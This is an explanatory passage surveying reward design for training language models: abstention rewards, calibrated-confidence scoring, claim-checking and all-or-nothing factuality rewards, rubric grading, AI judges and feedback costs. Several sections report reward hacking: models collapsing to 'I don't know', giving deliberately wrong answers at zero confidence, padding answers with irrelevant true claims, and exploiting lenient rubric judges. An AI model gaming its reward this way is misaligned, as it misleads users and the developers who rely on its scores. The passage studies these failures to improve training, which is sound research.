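The binary reward produced the most right answers but almost eliminated abstention, despite the instruction to admit uncertainty. With documents, the three-valued reward produced 7.8 points fewer right answers and 28.9 points fewer wrong ones than the binary reward. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 0.27 times as much harm as a right one does good, which corresponds to a threshold of about 21%. The binary reward is better for someone who only wants the best available guess.

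The main score in *TruthRL* is the rate of right answers minus the rate of wrong answers, which equals the average of the three-valued reward. A model trained on that reward should do well on that score, so the separate rates are more informative. They suggest the model learned when to abstain, as well as to abstain more often. When given documents, it was right on 70% of the questions it answered, compared with 52% for the model trained on the binary reward. On hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the binary-reward model was wrong on nearly all of them.

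The RLHF result is harder to interpret because the paper cites the method that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT but doesn't describe the preference comparisons or the reward model. Without documents, RLHF reduced wrong answers on CRAG from 44.5% to 35.3% but increased them on the three other tests. A reward model built to recognise supported answers, like GopherCite's, might have done better.

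#### Other ways to teach "I don't know"

Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, which uses supervised fine-tuning. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". With documents, the fine-tuned model was wrong 48.8% of the time, not much better than the untrained model. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, it replied "I don't know" to 91.3% of the questions and got only 2.4% right. It seems to have learned to say "I don't know" without learning when to say it. The model trained on the three-valued reward got 84.6% of the GSM8K problems right, slightly more than before training.

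DPO did no better when trained on a fixed set of preference pairs. For questions with no right answer among the 256 samples, the preferred reply was "I don't know" and the rejected one was a wrong answer. The trained model was wrong 51.1% of the time. Collecting new pairs from the updated model reduced the wrong-answer rate to 31.7% by the third round, but the rate rose to 42.8% in the fourth.

The researchers also tried rewarding abstention with +1 on questions they had labeled in advance as beyond the model's knowledge. This didn't improve on the simple three-valued reward. They suggest the labels go out of date because what a model can answer changes during training.

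### How the verifier can move the threshold

If a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention u, a model with probability p of being right has a higher expected reward from answering than from abstaining when 2p − 1 is greater than u, or when p is above (1 + u) / 2. Raising u should therefore lead to more abstention. Wei and colleagues tried three values of u on CRAG with documents, and abstention changed in the direction the formula predicts.

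| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

An unreliable verifier can raise the threshold by accident. If it wrongly rejects a fraction r of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, the model's answers earn +1 with probability p(1 − r) instead of p. Answering then pays only if

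p > t / (1 − r)

With t = 50% and r = 40%, the model has to be 83% likely to be right before answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know". If the verifier rejects at least half of all right answers, answering never has the higher expected reward, even when the model is certain.

This probably explains the result when Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model verifier with a rule-based one. The trained model got none of the CRAG questions right, got 3.6% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Such a high rate of false rejections is plausible, because Huang and colleagues saw rule-based verifiers reject many correct science answers.

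### When a model stops answering

The three-valued reward can fail even with a good verifier. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with the same rewards on 19,200 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, using a language model to judge the answers. Accuracy fell early in training at all three batch sizes they tried. At the smallest, 64, the model soon abstained on every question and could not recover, because every answer in a group then received the same reward.

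The researchers trace the problem to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these are the most common groups that affect abstention, and "I don't know" always gets a positive advantage in them. Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't help in these groups. If four of eight replies are wrong and four are "I don't know", the abstentions get an advantage of +1 whether they earn 0 or −0.9, because dividing by the standard deviation scales any difference to the same size. Since "I don't know" fits any question, the model may start to use it on questions it could have answered.

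KARL, the method they propose, changes the reward according to the group. If at least one answer is right, an abstention earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, it earns +1. Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use this reward and half use a 0/1 reward, which gives the model no reason to abstain. In the second, all questions use KARL's reward. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions:

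| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| 0/1 reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Fixed three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

When the first stage used only the 0/1 reward, the model stopped abstaining. It produced no abstentions in the second stage either, so training had none to reinforce.

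KARL's extra right answers may come partly from guessing more often. In a group of eight replies where the other seven are all attempts to answer, each with probability p of being right, an abstention earns +1 if all seven are wrong and −1 otherwise. That averages 2(1 − p)⁷ − 1, while an eighth attempt averages 2p − 1. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, an attempt therefore earns more on average than an abstention when p is greater than (1 − p)⁷, or above about 20%. The threshold would be about 13% in a group of 16, compared with 50% under the fixed reward.

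Compared with the fixed reward, KARL raised the share of right answers by 7.8 points and the share of wrong answers by 5.2 points. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 60%. For medical questions, the more cautious model trained with the fixed reward might be preferable.

*TruthRL* reports no complete collapse, but it does report some of the same caution. Without documents, the three-valued reward reduced Qwen2.5-7B's share of right answers from 22.7% to 18.6%, and the model abstained on more than two thirds of the questions. The two teams trained on different questions, so comparing their results can't show why only one team had a model that stopped answering altogether.

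### Rewarding an honest number

The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the user. Someone filling in a quiz sheet may welcome an answer with a 20% chance of being right, but a nurse checking a dose would not. If a model gives a probability of being right with each answer, users can set their own thresholds. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

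Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, describe a reward that encourages this, called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q², so high confidence pays off when the answer is right and costs most when it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

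p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise. The best policy is therefore to state the true probability, which earns p² on average. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 0% | 0.00 |

A reward for calibration could train a model to give wrong answers with a confidence of zero, since that is perfectly calibrated. RLCR prevents this because an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p² when the model states p as its confidence. The expected reward is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, 0.16 for one with a 40% chance, and zero for one that is certainly wrong. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating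 its actual probability.

#### Why the penalty needs a limit

Other scoring rules also reward honest confidence, but some of them undermine accuracy. The logarithmic score adds log q to the reward for a right answer and log(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one. An honest model then earns, on average,

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The model does better by giving such an answer whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

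This happens because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that a scoring rule is safe only if, at the same honest confidence p, the penalty for a right answer never exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by more than the reward for being right. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is at most 1. For the logarithmic score, it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Increasing the reward for right answers shrinks the range of p in which a wrong answer scores higher than a right one, but never eliminates it.

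To test this, the researchers built a task in which a model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could instead give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained on the logarithmic score, the model gave an invalid answer to nearly every question and got none right. It got 34.4% right when trained on the Brier score, with a calibration error of only 0.02.

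The danger may be smaller on real questions. A model trained with the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, did not collapse. It got 59.5% of the questions right, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often be unsure. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is ideal.

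| Training | Right, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Right, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone nearly always stated a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.37, equal to its share of wrong answers, as it would be for a model that always claimed certainty. The error fell from 0.53 during training only because the model became more accurate. On the other six tests, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

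RLCR reduced the error to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than from asking the model to discuss its doubts. When researchers told the RLCR model to skip that discussion, its error rose only to 0.09. The model trained on correctness alone still had an error of 0.34 when told to discuss its doubts.

The newer Qwen3-8B improved less, with its error on HotpotQA falling from 0.36 to 0.23. An average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large, because a user who trusts the stated confidence could be misled by about 20 percentage points.

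A low calibration error doesn't necessarily make a model useful. A model that is right 62% of the time can get a perfect calibration score by stating 62% confidence for every answer, which wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the RLCR model on HotpotQA, the right answer had the higher confidence about 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. Kalai and colleagues add that a model can hallucinate every answer and still be perfectly calibrated if it always states 0% confidence. They note that some users ignore low-confidence warnings, so withholding the answer may be better.

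Rewarding abstention is a poor way to train a model to state calibrated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, then made it answer every question and state its confidence. Its calibration error was 0.31. The reward had trained it only to judge whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%.

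### Rewarding confidence alone

*Rewarding Doubt* (2026), by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, also trains a model to state its confidence but has no separate reward for being right. Wei and colleagues describe it as using PPO, with a reward of log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. For any given answer, the model again does best by stating the true probability that it is right. However, an honest answer with a 90% chance of being right earns −0.33 on average, while a deliberate error with zero confidence earns 0. According to Damani and colleagues, the method limits the logarithm to keep the penalty finite, but this doesn't make right answers more valuable than deliberate errors.

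Damani and colleagues tested the idea with the Brier score instead of the logarithm, starting from a model already trained on correctness. When the reward applied to the whole reply, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. When the reward applied only to the part about confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08. *Rewarding Doubt* had already shown that this restriction can preserve accuracy, so the collapse shows the risk of applying such rewards to the whole reply but does not measure how well the original method works.

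### Calibration after RLHF

A language model has a probability it gives to an answer and a confidence it states in words, and training can affect the two differently. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities tend to be fairly well calibrated. Damani and colleagues cite several studies, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4, as evidence that reinforcement learning often makes calibration worse and leaves models overconfident.

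The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how this can happen to the probabilities. Suppose a model gives one name 60% of the time and another 40%, and the first name is right on 60% of such questions. A reward model scores the first name one point higher. With b = 0.5, training raises its probability to

(0.6 × 7.39) / (0.6 × 7.39 + 0.4) = 92%

The first name is still right only 60% of the time. Correctness rewards can do the same damage as RLHF, because a model that can't tell these questions apart gets the most reward by always giving the more likely name.

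The confidence a model states may stay better calibrated after RLHF than its probabilities do. Tian and colleagues found this in a 2023 study, which Damani and colleagues cite. But a reward model scores a statement of confidence like any other text, by whether people would like it. If annotators tend to prefer answers that sound sure, right or wrong, the model earns extra reward for sounding sure on every question. The Brier score would penalize this whenever the answer was wrong. Annotators could penalize it only if they noticed the error, and Hosking and colleagues found that people missed the most factual errors in assertive texts.

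One remedy is to include stated confidence scores in the reward model's training, so that the reward can take them into account. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), by Leng and colleagues, uses this approach.

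## What can be rewarded when there is no single correct answer?

Rewards for abstention and honest confidence still depend on judging whether each answer is right, and for many questions this can't be done by comparing it with a stored answer. A short biography can be written well in many ways, each mentioning different facts. Good advice about whether to take a job abroad depends on the person's situation. People disagree about whether voting should be compulsory, so any stored answer would favor one side.

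Rewarding a model for matching the wording of an example answer works badly on open-ended requests. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 such requests, each with an example answer. One reward they used was BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The model trained with BLEU averaged 31.6 on five tests of open-ended requests, compared with 36.3 for supervised fine-tuning on the example answers.

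### Checking an answer claim by claim

One option is to check the parts of an answer separately. VeriScore uses a language model to split the answer into factual claims, searches the web for each claim, and uses a model to decide whether the results support it. The reward can then be the share of claims that are supported. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut the checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, which made the method practical for training.

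Used alone, this share favours short or trivial answers, because stating one correct fact is much easier than stating 50 without a mistake. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore used a longer formula, in which F is the number of supported claims and T the total:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The second term, weighted by λ, rewards detail, and the third, weighted by μ, rewards relevance and general quality. The table shows scores for four invented answers to "Who is Leon Wildes?", using λ = 0.1 and leaving out the third term.

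| Answer | Supported share | F / (T + 1) | With the detail term |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true claim | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Ten safe claims, all supported | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| Fifty claims, 40 supported | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.16 |
| Forty supported claims about immigration law | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.35 |

The last answer scores highest although it contains almost nothing about Wildes. In an early experiment, a model similarly replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

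The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of the reward. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Share | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
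| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail without relevance produced answers with the highest share of supported claims, but they were the least popular. They contained many general statements that were true but irrelevant. Rewarding only the share of supported claims did not make answers less detailed here, perhaps because adding 1 to T favours answers with more claims.

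These gains may be hard to repeat. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods of this general kind and could not fully reproduce any of them. With the reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, the supported share in biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%. That run used a tenth of the original training, so it is a weak test of the method. The run did confirm that the reward favours padding, since the score rose with the number of true claims that didn't address the question. Another model in the comparison had the highest supported share on biographies because its biographies were about one sentence long and averaged 0.6 claims.

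The claim checker also makes mistakes, mostly by rejecting claims it should accept. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A true claim counts against the answer if the search finds no support for it, so this reward could teach a model to prefer well-documented facts to obscure ones.

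A model can also inflate its score by repeating claims. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model whose developers group claims with the same meaning and count each group once. They also make the penalty for false claims depend on how well the answer performs the medical task.

### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, propose a simpler reward called binary retrieval-augmented reward. Before training, they collect up to ten web pages for each question. When the model answers, a program picks the eight passages most relevant to the answer, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the answer as a whole contradicts them. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise, so claims that the passages don't mention don't lower the reward.

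They compared rewards by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The last two columns are scores for which higher is better.

| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | General requests (AlpacaEval) | Average of ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Judge's overall rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
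| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The all-or-nothing reward reduced errors most and left other abilities almost unchanged. In biographies, claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims per answer barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). The VeriScore reward in this comparison appears to have had no relevance term, so the table doesn't show how well the full formula from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues works.

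"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns a reward of 1, the same as a right answer. On reward alone, a model that is less than certain should always abstain. The KL penalty prevents this by making ideal training multiply the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor. Suppose a model starts with 30% right answers, 60% wrong ones and 10% abstentions on one question. If training removes the wrong answers, the 3-to-1 ratio of right answers to abstentions remains, so the model ends up with 75% right answers and 25% abstentions. On a question where it starts with 2% right, 88% wrong and 10% abstentions, it ends up abstaining 83% of the time.

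The trained model learned to abstain selectively. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it abstained 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When told to guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not reduced its ability to answer.

#### What this reward prevents

Suppose an answer contains nine true claims and one false one. Under a graded reward, adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the supported share from 90% to 95%. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the answer earns 0 until the model corrects or removes the false claim. Small style changes that might gain a few points from a grader also earn nothing unless they change the verdict.

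Making the reward binary isn't enough, though. Chen, Asai and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to answers with a VeriScore above 0.5, and the model still became worse at general requests. They also used the same verifier to rate factuality from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in styles that the verifier rated highly. They attribute their result to judging the whole answer and giving no partial credit.

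The reward still favours answers with fewer claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims is free of errors 77% of the time, but one with 20 claims only 36%. So with a weak KL penalty, the model learned to write very short answers. A penalty three times as strong prevented this.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found the same problem with a stricter reward, which gave 1 only if every factual sentence had support. They also scored each answer on how well it covered a list of key points for the question. With the stricter reward, Qwen3-4B's share of fully supported answers rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but its coverage score fell from 0.46 to 0.33. Rewarding coverage alone raised the coverage score to 0.55 but cut the share of fully supported answers to 9.7%. Rewarding a weighted sum of support, coverage and relevance improved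 both measures modestly, to 27.3% of answers fully supported and a coverage score of 0.50. An all-or-nothing check can stop a model from mixing errors with true statements, but it doesn't penalise leaving out something important.

### Grading with a rubric

A rubric can reward what an answer ought to include. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each training question, usually with a reference answer as a guide. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

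sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all weights

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic, with a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but the reference answer is only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can do harm.

The table applies the rubric to two invented replies. One calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving it all. The other recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation. The language model that wrote the rubric gave each criterion a number and a label such as "essential". For training, the researchers used the labels and set a weight for each by hand.

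| Criterion | Original weight | Training weight | Full dose | Cautious dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then adjusts the dose | 3 | 0.7 | First half | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
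| Notes that the deficit is severe and needs caution | 2 | 0.3 | No | No |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | −1 if missing | 0.9 if present | No | Yes |

If a lenient judge accepted the half-met criterion, the full dose would win by 10 points to 9 under the original weights, even though it is the dangerous recommendation. Under the training weights, the cautious dose would win instead, by 2.6 to 2.4, or 0.49 to 0.45 after dividing by the total of 5.3. A strict judge would prefer the cautious dose under either set of weights.

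Gunjal and colleagues found that rewards based on rubrics worked better than ratings given without them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test graded against criteria written by physicians. The model scored 35.9% after training with rubrics, 31.7% with a judge that rated each answer against a reference answer, and 23.9% with a judge that had no reference. In the best version, the judge used the rubric to give each answer one overall rating, which avoids fixed weights for the criteria but makes the reward harder to inspect.

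GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and also graded the HealthBench test, so the model may partly have learned what GPT-4o-mini accepts. That explanation doesn't apply to multiple-choice science questions with known answers, where training with rubrics also helped. But the relative gain over ratings without a reference was smaller there, up to 7% compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

#### Meeting the criteria without improving the answer

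A later study from the same company, Scale AI, shows how large this problem can become. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics and had three stronger models check the training judge's verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. The training judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only part of a criterion, as the lenient judge does in the bicarbonate example. With a stronger training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

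The rubrics were also incomplete, so a better judge didn't solve the problem. When the three checkers used the medical rubrics, they preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training improved completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

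The researchers suggest that the disagreement comes from what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. However, AI judges rather than people made these overall comparisons, so some of the disagreement may come from the judges' own preferences.

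Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw the same pattern that Gao and colleagues had found with reward models. The training judge's score kept rising, while a stronger judge's score peaked and then fell by about 22 points on science questions. To counter this, they ignore a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always raises the score. Dropping about half of the criteria reduced the fall to 16 points.

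### Key words from a reference answer

Jiang and colleagues train without a judge. Before training, a language model lists the key points of a reference answer, picks out short key words for each, and writes small programs that check features such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of a content score and a style score.

The content score depends on how many key words appear in the same order as in the reference. For the bicarbonate question, the key words might be "partial correction", "150 mEq" and "four hours". A reply with only the last two would score 2/3 on this point. If there are several reference answers, the program uses the best match for each point.

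On the five tests of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 39.8 with this reward, 37.3 with a conventional reward model and 37.2 with rubrics graded by GPT-4o-mini. Supervised fine-tuning on ten times as many examples gave 38.5. The advantage over these methods was small but also appeared with a 3-billion-parameter model.

A program can check this reward exactly, but it checks only how closely a reply resembles an example. The reply "a partial correction of 150 mEq over four hours would be useless" contains every key word and would get full marks for content.

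### AI judges in place of people

Developers can also ask a language model which of two answers is better, as DeepSeek did to build R1's reward model for helpfulness. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) use a typical instruction in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They give the model six criteria, including accuracy and helpfulness, and tell it to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The model writes a short explanation before its verdict.

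Strong LLM judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat, according to research cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), but agreement varies with the task and the raters' expertise. *PromptOps* (2026) advises comparing such figures with how often people agree with each other. By that standard, 80% is high, since the annotators in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* agreed on 72% of comparisons, though the tasks differ. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics improved judges' agreement with human preferences at every model size, especially for small judges.

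A model judge that agrees with people can still be inaccurate, because people and models share some biases. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both, and in which models favoured long answers even more than people did. Models also tend to favour answers from their own model family, even when they grade with rubrics, according to research cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026).

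Some of these biases have weakened. Lukassen and colleagues found that language-model judges from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. Cheaper judges, which return a probability for each option without writing any text, changed their verdict more often and were also sensitive to tone. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical judge of this kind from 99% to 42%.

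### Who chooses the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues describe rubrics as a middle ground between correctness rewards and preference rankings. A rubric whose only criterion is "matches the reference answer" is an ordinary correctness reward, while one whose only criterion is "is the better answer overall" relies entirely on the judge's preference. In most rubrics, a judge can check the criteria fairly objectively, but someone has to choose which criteria to include and how much each should count.

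The other methods involve similar choices. In claim checking, developers decide which sources count as evidence, and that choice can matter more than the training method. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of claims counted as supported fell by about 20 percentage points for models that gave long answers.

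A language model can write useful criteria if it has a good answer to work from. On HealthBench, training with rubrics that a model wrote using reference answers led to a score of 35.9%, about the same as training with human-written rubrics (34.8%). When the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, the score was 32.0%. Expert judgement therefore still shaped the reward through the reference answers.

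For a contested question, such as whether voting should be compulsory, a program can check claims about turnout, and a rubric can require arguments from both sides. But someone still has to decide which arguments a good answer must include and whether it may reach a conclusion. Two people who disagree about compulsory voting could write rubrics that rank the same two answers in opposite orders, even if a judge applies both correctly.

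## What does each signal cost, and how do developers combine them?

The cost of feedback includes writing rubrics, storing reference answers and choosing between replies. Developers also have to make these judgements reusable, usually as a set of reference answers or a reward model, and pay for the computing that generates answers and updates the policy. If the policy learns to exploit the signal, they pay to repair the signal and may have to repeat the training.

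### The price of a judgement

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference comparison costs $1 or more, sometimes over $10, while feedback from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Much of the range comes from how difficult the task is. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives prices for a quick task, deciding whether a TikTok comment is hate speech. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers decided whether "they" meant one person or several. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used a 2022 project to estimate the price of a crowdworker's comparison, and calculated the cost of having the open model Qwen-3-32B do the same job. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed 51 practising lawyers as they judged legal work written by AI.

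| Judgement | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B compares two answers once | $0.0003 |
| GPT-5.2 labels a comment | $0.001 |
| A person labels a comment | $0.08 |
| A crowdworker interprets "they" (usable answers only) | $0.93 |
| A crowdworker compares two answers | $1.30 |
| A lawyer compares two documents | $4 |
| A lawyer scores one document with a rubric | $10 |

The crowdworkers who interpreted "they" nominally cost $0.41 per example, but the researchers had to pay all of them and kept only the reliable workers' answers, which more than doubled the price. The lawyers' prices assume $125 an hour. Yang and colleagues valued most of the lawyers' time at that rate, but they valued lawyers from large firms at $1,000 an hour, which would make each judgement eight times as expensive.

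On December 5, 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs showed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour for people who train AI. At that rate, a two-minute comparison costs $1.67 before any platform fees. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists median rates for specialists in law, medicine and finance from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, and *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of oncologists at up to $500 an hour.

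### Contracts, computing and repairs

Developers who want a reward model usually buy comparisons in bulk. Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Buyers often discard much of the early data because the annotators are still learning what the developers want. The comparisons also go out of date, since they work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Meta collected preferences for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

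Computing can cost as much as a contract of this size. According to the RLHF Book, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, or about $294,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. That total includes training R1-Zero, which generated about 5.3 million answers during training, so each answer cost at most about 5.5 cents. Paying people $1 per answer to judge them would have cost $5.3 million.

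How much work a repair takes depends on the signal. Developers can correct a faulty rule in a verifier and use the verifier again immediately. To repair a reward model, they usually need new comparisons that include the answers it overrated. In either case, they may also have to discard the model that learned to exploit the flaw and train a new one.

### A budget for 10,000 questions

Suppose a developer has 10,000 factual questions and the policy writes eight answers to each, for 80,000 answers per pass through the questions. The budget below assumes these prices:

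- $1 to write and check a reference answer, and $0.001 for a language model to compare a reply with it
- $1.30 for each of 20,000 preference comparisons, and $0.0001 for the reward model to score a reply
- $1 for a person to judge a reply
- $0.05 in computing to generate a reply and train on it

| | Reference answers | Reward model | Human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | $10,000 | $26,000 | $0 |
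| Judging 80,000 answers | $80 | $8 | $80,000 |
| Computing | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| **Total for one pass** | **$14,080** | **$30,008** | **$84,000** |
| **Total for ten passes** | **$50,800** | **$66,080** | **$840,000** |

The policy writes new answers on every pass, so human verdicts cost another $80,000 each time. Reference answers and reward models can be reused at almost no extra cost, and after ten passes computing is the largest expense for both. *SP^2DPO* (2026) similarly notes that developers pay once for AI annotations of preference data and can reuse them across several models.

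Human verdicts are also slow. The people in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* needed one to two hours per 100 examples. At that speed, a pass would take 800 to 1,600 hours of work, and training would have to pause after each batch to wait for the verdicts.

If the policy exploits the signal and the developer has to correct the signal and repeat all ten passes, the total cost rises by about $41,000 with a verifier, or about $47,000 with a reward model if the repair takes 5,000 new comparisons.

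Reference answers can cost more to prepare than a reward model when there are many questions. Each reference answer covers a single question, while a reward model can score answers to new questions of a similar kind. At these prices, reference answers cost more once there are over 26,000 questions. They can also cost more when experts write them. If a lawyer at $125 an hour takes ten minutes to write each reference answer, 10,000 of them cost about $208,000, while 20,000 comparisons at $4 each cost $80,000. But exams and existing datasets can supply reference answers almost for free.

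### Paying for a second opinion

Raters make mistakes, and a majority vote is the obvious way to reduce them. Suppose each rater is right with probability p and their errors are independent. A majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

and a majority of five with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

The table uses p = 73%, about how often annotators agreed with the researchers when comparing summaries. In the last column, raters are still right 73% of the time on average, but on one question in five, every rater is wrong.

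| Raters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one question in five fools everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 82% | 78% |
| 5 | 87% | 80% |

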